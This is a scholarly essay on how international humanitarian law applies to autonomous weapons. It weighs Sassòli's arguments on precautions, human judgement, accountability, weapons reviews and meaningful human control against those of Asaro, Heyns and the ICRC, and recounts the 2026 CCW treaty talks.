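Attackers must take feasible precautions. Sassòli argues that feasibility depends on what the people using an autonomous weapon could do, not on what the weapon itself could do. Suppose a unit sends a weapon with poor cameras to attack a building when it could easily have sent a drone with good ones. The unit cannot excuse a mistake by saying that the weapon was unable to look more closely. The ICRC takes much the same view. If another weapon would have allowed a warning or human intervention before the strike, the attacker may have to use that one.

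Sassòli adds that autonomy can make new precautions feasible. A machine can hover over a courtyard and look again while under fire, a risk few officers would order a soldier to take.

Sassòli would compare the weapon with an average soldier and let its strengths offset its weaknesses. It might be worse than a soldier at reading gestures but better at seeing in the dark. The comparison has to be made separately for each attack, so a good record against tanks at night would not justify sending the same weapon into a village at noon. According to Sassòli, the weapon would have to make this comparison itself before it could hand an attack back to a human. It would therefore need to estimate both its own chance of error and how well a soldier would do in that place.

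Christof Heyns derived a slightly stricter minimum from the same provision on precautions, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. He argued that because the article requires attackers to minimize civilian casualties, a machine would have to perform at least marginally better than humans. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, sets the bar at a "competent and conscientious human soldier", which excludes the careless soldiers who pull an average down. Sassòli's own account of feasibility may set a higher standard than his average soldier. If a commander has a safer means available and can practicably use it, she cannot defend choosing an autonomous weapon by showing that it matches an average soldier.

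Sassòli calls the duty to interrupt an unlawful attack "particularly tricky" for autonomous weapons. He infers that makers must build them to perceive changes in the environment as well as a human being does. The Harpy automatically breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting, but a weapon that senses only radar signals would fall short of this standard because it would not detect a school bus pulling up beside the antenna.

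The duty also requires more than sensing what happens near the target. In the invented example, nothing changes at the farmhouse, and the news that makes the attack unlawful is at headquarters. The commander would need a way to contact the weapon and call off the attack. The ICRC wants designers to provide one, and to include a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism in weapons that nobody can recall.

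### Whether a human must judge each attack

Peter Asaro rejects Sassòli's starting premise. He told the ICRC meeting that Article 57 implicitly requires moral reasoning, because commanders must weigh the potential harm to civilians against military necessity "for each and every attack". He uses "moral reasoning" to mean looking at a situation from conflicting perspectives, weighing values that have no common measure, and choosing a course for which one can take responsibility. He thinks algorithms cannot do this and might at best approximate the choices people make.

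The article does not mention moral reasoning, so Asaro has to argue that it is implied. He grants that the drafters did not envision a machine making such decisions, and says people should now consider whether it is acceptable for one to do so. His argument is therefore partly about what the law should become. It is strongest on proportionality, where somebody has to weigh lives against military advantage and Sassòli has no formula to replace that judgment. It is weaker on whether a radar is hostile, because deciding that takes very little moral reasoning.

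Asaro and Sassòli also disagree about when a human has to do the reasoning. Sassòli lets the people who plan an attack reason beforehand and from a distance, by setting the parameters. Asaro would say that they have reasoned about a type of attack, not the one that happens. He accepts that artillery crews do not consciously pick out every person they hit, but he thinks a human still makes the targeting decision, with an understanding of the weapon and its likely impact.

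The ICRC now takes a position close to Asaro's, though on legal grounds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) sets out its current reading of the targeting rules. The ICRC's bluntest statement of it, in an executive summary added in 2026, is that distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC contradicts Sassòli almost word for word in its view that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" call for partly value-based assessments that cannot be entirely reduced to a quantitative formula.

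The ICRC also holds that an attack begins when somebody activates the weapon, so the human assessment has to come before then. In the invented example, the commander therefore had to consider at two o'clock whether her plans might change before eight. If they might well change, and a strike could then become disproportionate, she should not have released the weapon on those terms. Sassòli would let her release it and send the new value at four.

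Sari disputes the ICRC's timing. He argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found it, so part of the duty must be carried out after launch, and the machine may do some of it. In the example, the proportionality rule would not apply until five o'clock, when the weapon selects a particular vehicle. He sees three ways to comply at that point. Humans can make the assessment with data from the weapon's sensors, which slows the attack. The machine can make it, though he thinks present AI is not sophisticated enough. The weapon can also break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would make it much less useful.

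Sari's account supports Sassòli's division of labour in verifying targets, but not his premise about values, because Sari describes proportionality as requiring "contextual and value-based judgments". Sari does not address Sassòli's 2014 argument on this point. He cites Sassòli's 2024 treatise only for the narrower claim that the relevant assessments must come before the attack is carried out.

Governments have not settled this either. A draft text that the chair of the CCW talks circulated on 5 June 2026 calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". As Sari points out, this could mean that a human must make every legal assessment, or only that a human must be responsible for assessments that a machine has helped to make.

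## Human responsibility, weapons reviews and the call for a ban

Sassòli would let a machine apply the law of targeting, but he holds that the law is addressed only to people and so cannot bind a machine. On this view, an autonomous weapon that shoots a surrendering soldier breaks no rule, just as a rifle would not, though somebody may have broken one by building, programming or releasing it. His claim excludes machines but does not exempt states, whose duties he discusses in the same 2014 summary for the ICRC.

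### Planners at a distance

Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sassòli holds that these must be human beings, though they may work far from the attack as long as they set the weapon's parameters, ensure it stays within them and keep it supplied with information.

Each condition corresponds to a different kind of human failure. Suppose an officer orders a weapon to attack tanks inside a ten-kilometre square until noon. If she sets no limit on strikes beside houses, she has chosen her parameters badly. If the software mistakes tractors for tanks, somebody failed to make sure that the weapon keeps to its parameters. If headquarters agrees to a local truce at eleven and nobody updates the weapon, it lacks information it needs. A person did something wrong or failed to act in all three cases, but it is obvious who that person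 is only in the first.

Engineers do much of the programming of autonomous weapons in peacetime. Sassòli's proposal to extend IHL to this work serves fairly well for state responsibility. According to a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022), state responsibility depends on whether an international obligation was breached and whether the conduct is attributable to the state. When an army fires a weapon programmed to ignore the law, the breach occurs at that point and the conduct is the state's, so the state can be held responsible without anyone identifying the engineer.

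Sassòli writes that "for criminal responsibility, the issue is trickier," but does not explain why. One reason is that a war crime needs a link to an armed conflict, and an engineer who writes targeting code in peacetime may have no particular war in mind. Another is that an act must already be criminal when somebody commits it, so a court cannot convict the engineer on the basis of a scholar's proposal that IHL should cover earlier conduct.

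### The accountability gap

Christof Heyns took up this problem at the same ICRC meeting. He said the law can deal with someone who deliberately programs a machine to cause a massacre, but he was more worried about things going wrong in normal, authorized use.

The commander who released the weapon is the most obvious person to hold responsible, but criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind, and Heyns doubted that a court could expect her to "foresee the unforeseeable". She would say that she had permission to use the weapon and relied on people who understood it better. The doctrine of command responsibility does not obviously help, because it currently concerns the acts of humans under a commander's control. Each programmer usually wrote only one component, perhaps for a product that also had civilian uses. Manufacturers might face product liability or even corporate prosecution,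 but this was largely untested. States can owe compensation, though Heyns noted that they had seldom been held liable in this way for violations of IHL. He feared that responsibility spread over so many people and institutions would lose its practical effect.

Heyns also imagined the accused arguing that "the machine did it", meaning that it made its own decisions and nobody could have foreseen them. He thought judges might sympathize with that argument even where the law assigns responsibility to somebody. The accountability gap could therefore persist in practice even after lawyers had closed it in law. The ESIL essay on meaningful human control describes the result in legal terms: an act may objectively amount to an international crime while nobody has the mental element needed for a conviction.

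A sentry who honestly mistakes a surrendering man for an attacker may have done something terrible without committing a war crime. If a machine makes the same mistake, the absence of a criminal is not by itself a new problem. The new problem is that a software fault repeats itself, but people can also learn of the fault from earlier incidents. Heyns acknowledged that such high-tech equipment would record its every move. An officer who releases the weapon again after reading the record of the first incident can no longer claim that the second was unforeseeable.

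Other speakers in 2014 thought the gap was narrower than Heyns did. According to Wareham, Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen told the CCW that accountability was mainly a question of command and control, that the decisive moment was the launch, and that neither the programmer nor the commander would escape the law. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth argued at the ICRC meeting that if an autonomous system replaced a drone's crew, the crew's moral responsibility would pass to the people above them, from squadron commander to prime minister. Lee's account of moral responsibility is plausible, but it gives a prosecutor little help in proving what any of those people knew.

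Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can predict what a weapon will do. If they always can, as Sassòli assumes, whoever releases it knows enough to be held responsible for the result. If they cannot, his own reasoning counts against using it. The remaining case is a weapon with a known error rate. A commander may know that about one strike in two hundred will hit the wrong target without knowing which, and it is not obvious that this knowledge makes her guilty of anything when it happens. Criminal lawyers were still working on such cases a decade later. Gaeta (2024) published an essay from a project she led, with Swiss public funding, on who should bear criminal responsibility when autonomous weapons are involved in war crimes.

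### What a weapons review would have to test

Sassòli mentions Article 36 only once in his summary, as the part of IHL that applies in peacetime without further agreement. It is therefore the only part of existing law that clearly requires a state to examine an autonomous weapon before a war begins.

Sassòli's other conditions amount to a demanding test programme. Reviewers would have to establish that the weapon stays within its parameters, recognizes lawful targets and surrendering soldiers as well as an average soldier does, and notices changes in its surroundings as well as a person would. They would also have to check that it reports when it cannot carry out an attack and that an enemy cannot easily tamper with it. The parameters he wants for comparing machines with humans would set the standard a weapon must meet to pass.

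Even with a pass mark, the testing would be laborious. To be 95% confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. If those trials took place in open country, they would be little evidence of how the weapon would perform in a town.

A weapon that keeps learning after its review is even harder to assess, because the version used is no longer the version that passed. The ICRC now says that machine learning which changes how a weapon functions after activation could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful under existing rules. Sassòli was considering weapons that can learn, but he could accept the ICRC's point by requiring that learning stop before the review or by limiting it to functions that cannot affect what the weapon attacks.

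According to Wareham, India asked the CCW in May 2014 whether Article 36 could suffice, since it dates from a time when humans had the central role in using force. In his ICRC summary, Peter Asaro asked whether a weapon could pass its review and obey IHL in some uses, yet do harm once many armies had adopted it. A state's review of its own purchase is poorly suited to detecting that kind of harm.

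Heyns suggested that reviews might also attach limits of time and place to an approval, along with rules on training and licensing operators and on trade in the weapons. He added that states might need an equivalent procedure for weapons used by police. In his 2013 report, excerpted in the ICRC's casebook, he also wanted states to be more open about how they conduct their reviews. At the CCW, Nils Melzer proposed that governments develop common guidance, and the Netherlands described an expert committee that weighs ethical, technical, social and political matters as well as legal ones. These proposals would improve reviews by conscientious states but would not address states that review their weapons badly or not at all.

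### The case for prohibition

Calls for a ban on autonomous weapons began before Human Rights Watch's report of November 2012, which brought the demand to wide attention. The ICRC's casebook reprints one from that March by the campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews. A pre-emptive ban takes effect before armies have the weapons, and the usual precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch based its case largely on compliance with existing law. According to Wareham, its representative told the CCW in 2014 that the weapons' inability to comply was "a major problem" and that new law was the best solution.

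Human Rights Watch's later work relies on international human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that most of the risks of autonomous weapons infringe that law. Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use such weapons too. If a border guard's robot fires on a crowd, the law of targeting may not apply, in which case Sassòli's argument about compliance with IHL does not cover it.

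Heyns asked for less in 2013, proposing national moratoria that would have stopped work on the weapons while governments decided what to do about them. His summary for the ICRC sets out the dignity argument, that handing life-and-death decisions to machines is wrong even when the machines follow every rule. On this view, it wrongs enemy soldiers whom IHL allows an army to kill, as well as civilians. Heyns concluded that because the weapons may affect dignity, there must be very good reasons for deploying them, and that using them without clear accountability would be irresponsible and, he would argue, unlawful. Heyns (2017) wrote of "death by algorithm" and held that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to that of a human, who can act as a free moral agent.

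Asaro goes furthest on moral grounds, telling the ICRC meeting that a lawful killing may still be wrong. IHL may permit an army to kill an enemy soldier whose death it does not need, but it is morally better to achieve the objective and spare him. Asaro thinks that only another rational or moral agent can decide whether there is sufficient reason to take a life. Because an algorithm cannot do this, he considers any killing without meaningful human control arbitrary by definition, even if existing IHL allows it. He compared autonomous weapons with slavery and torture, which are evil partly because they diminish the value of human beings in general. Some people dismiss such objections as the "ugh" factor, but Asaro replied that IHL's prohibition of weapons that cause superfluous injury also began as a feeling.

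Asaro also put the burden of proof on the weapons' proponents. Because the benefits are uncertain and the dangers include political instability and hacking, he wanted proponents to establish processes that would "guarantee" better protection of civilians. The United States instead asked the CCW on what basis anyone can declare a weapon illegal in itself if it can be used lawfully, and who has to prove it. Asaro has the stronger position on policy, since a government that wants to introduce a new way of killing should be able to give evidence that it will do more good than harm. But no weapon in service comes with a guarantee, and demanding one would decide the question before anyone had looked at the evidence.

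India, Heyns and others at the CCW also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of several treaties under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. Melzer, Waxman and the United States denied that it prohibits any particular weapon. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause effective in dealing with rapid changes in technology.

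### How far Sassòli's reply reaches

Sassòli's general reply is that most objections of principle either fail once autonomous weapons are compared with the alternatives or misread IHL. This reply works much better against some objections than against others, and his summary does not address them one by one.

A comparison with artillery weakens the dignity argument somewhat. A conscript killed by a shell from twenty kilometres away dies without any gunner having considered him as a person, and IHL permits the shell. If a planner sets narrow parameters and an autonomous weapon kills him ten minutes later, it is hard to see why his death is a greater affront to his dignity. Asaro's point that gunners still make a targeting decision matters more the longer the weapon searches and the less its users know about what it will find.

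Comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers and guided missiles also helps address concerns about accountability, because often nobody can be prosecuted when a soldier makes an honest mistake or a guided missile malfunctions. The comparison is less helpful in deciding when a programmer is responsible, which Sassòli himself considers unsettled.

Asaro's claim that lawful killing can be wrong remains almost intact. He accepts that IHL may permit the killing and wants to change the law, so he does not misread it. The summary also lacks the evidence he demands that the benefits are likely. It shows how autonomous weapons could spare civilians if several assumptions hold, but not how often armies would buy weapons that satisfy them.

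At the CCW, Japan and India suggested that autonomous weapons could make states readier to use force, and Belarus warned of an arms race. Melzer answered that states already have a duty to settle disputes peacefully. That is true, but the worry was that they would neglect this duty more often if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. Sassòli compares one attack with another, which cannot settle this, because even if each strike harmed fewer civilians than a soldier's would, more wars could still raise the total.

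### The treatise and meaningful human control

The catalogue keywords for Sassòli's *International Humanitarian Law: Rules, Controversies, and Solutions to Problems Arising in Warfare* (2019) include autonomous weapons and the addressees of IHL. The second edition of the treatise, *International Humanitarian Law* (2024), adds a section on meaningful human control. Sassòli explained the addition in an April 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, *New Challenges and Old Problems for International Humanitarian Law*.

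At the CCW in 2014, meaningful human control was the main point of common ground, and most of the states that spoke wanted humans to keep it over targeting and attack. Heyns had argued that accountability follows control, so every state should have a duty to ensure such control over each attack, though he expected disputes over its meaning. Ten years later, Sassòli found a large consensus that states may use the weapons only under meaningful human control, but he feared it was a "façade consensus". A human who merely confirms or interrupts a machine's suggestions could become an alibi, because the machine processes data thousands of times faster than she can and people tend to trust computers too much. He doubted that states would soon accept a meaningful operational definition.

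Sassòli's own definition draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik and has three parts, each of which can make up for weakness in another. The first, awareness, requires users to know what the weapon can do, what environment it will enter and how the two will interact. They need not understand how the software works, but they must understand the risk that nobody can explain a particular output. Somebody must also examine afterwards what the weapon did and where it failed. The second, "weaponeering", is the decision whether to use an autonomous weapon for the mission. The third, context control, means choosing the weapon's settings and restricting where and for how long it operates.

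Sassòli says the most controversial question is whether humans must also be able to intervene during the operation. If they must, the weapon needs a permanent communication link, the ability to explain what it is doing or recommending, and lethal functions that switch off when the link fails. The alternative is to design the weapon beforehand to comply without intervention, which requires stronger control in other respects. He is wary of giving a human only a veto, because passive supervisors stop paying attention.

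Following Kwik, Sassòli says this scheme addresses both predictability and accountability. Restricting what the weapon can do makes it more predictable, and a person who has studied its limits, chosen to use it and set its boundaries is both mentally involved in the result and a cause of it. This improves on the 2014 summary, which was based on the assumption that makers could keep the weapon under control and contained much less about what its users had to know. It also helps with Heyns's commander, who could hardly plead ignorance of a weapon she had been obliged to study. It helps less in criminal cases where she understood the risk, took every reasonable step and was unlucky.

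The two texts are harder to reconcile on communication. In 2014 Sassòli demanded that the weapon be constantly updated on military plans, which requires a communication link. The 2024 article leaves open whether a link is necessary and does not return to military advantage. The positions are compatible if weapons without a link operate only where there are no civilians whose harm must be weighed against military advantage, or for so short a time that plans cannot change.

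### The ICRC's proposals and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target humans directly. For all others, it wants limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and on the situations of use, so that the weapons operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Humans would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

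Sassòli's 2014 conditions already ruled out unpredictable weapons, and his interim limits also kept autonomous weapons out of attacks that need a proportionality assessment. He and the ICRC differ most sharply over targeting people. He would have allowed some attacks on enemy forces once a weapon could recognize surrender, while the ICRC would prohibit such attacks however good the recognition became. The ICRC also insists that humans be able to intervene, which he left open in 2024.

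States had a chance to start negotiating such rules at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of a push to finish a treaty within a year. But the CCW works by consensus among its parties, which number 128 according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

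Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing IHL and develop further rules where appropriate. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were removed by half past three. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia, while the account in Bot Mutiny attributes the collapse to Russian objections.

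Friday's text came close to an agreement among states on how existing law applies when a machine carries out the attack, which Sassòli had wanted since 2014, but the final mandate does not guarantee one. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding.

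Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. A group of willing states did this in 1997, when they agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines without waiting for consensus. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty.
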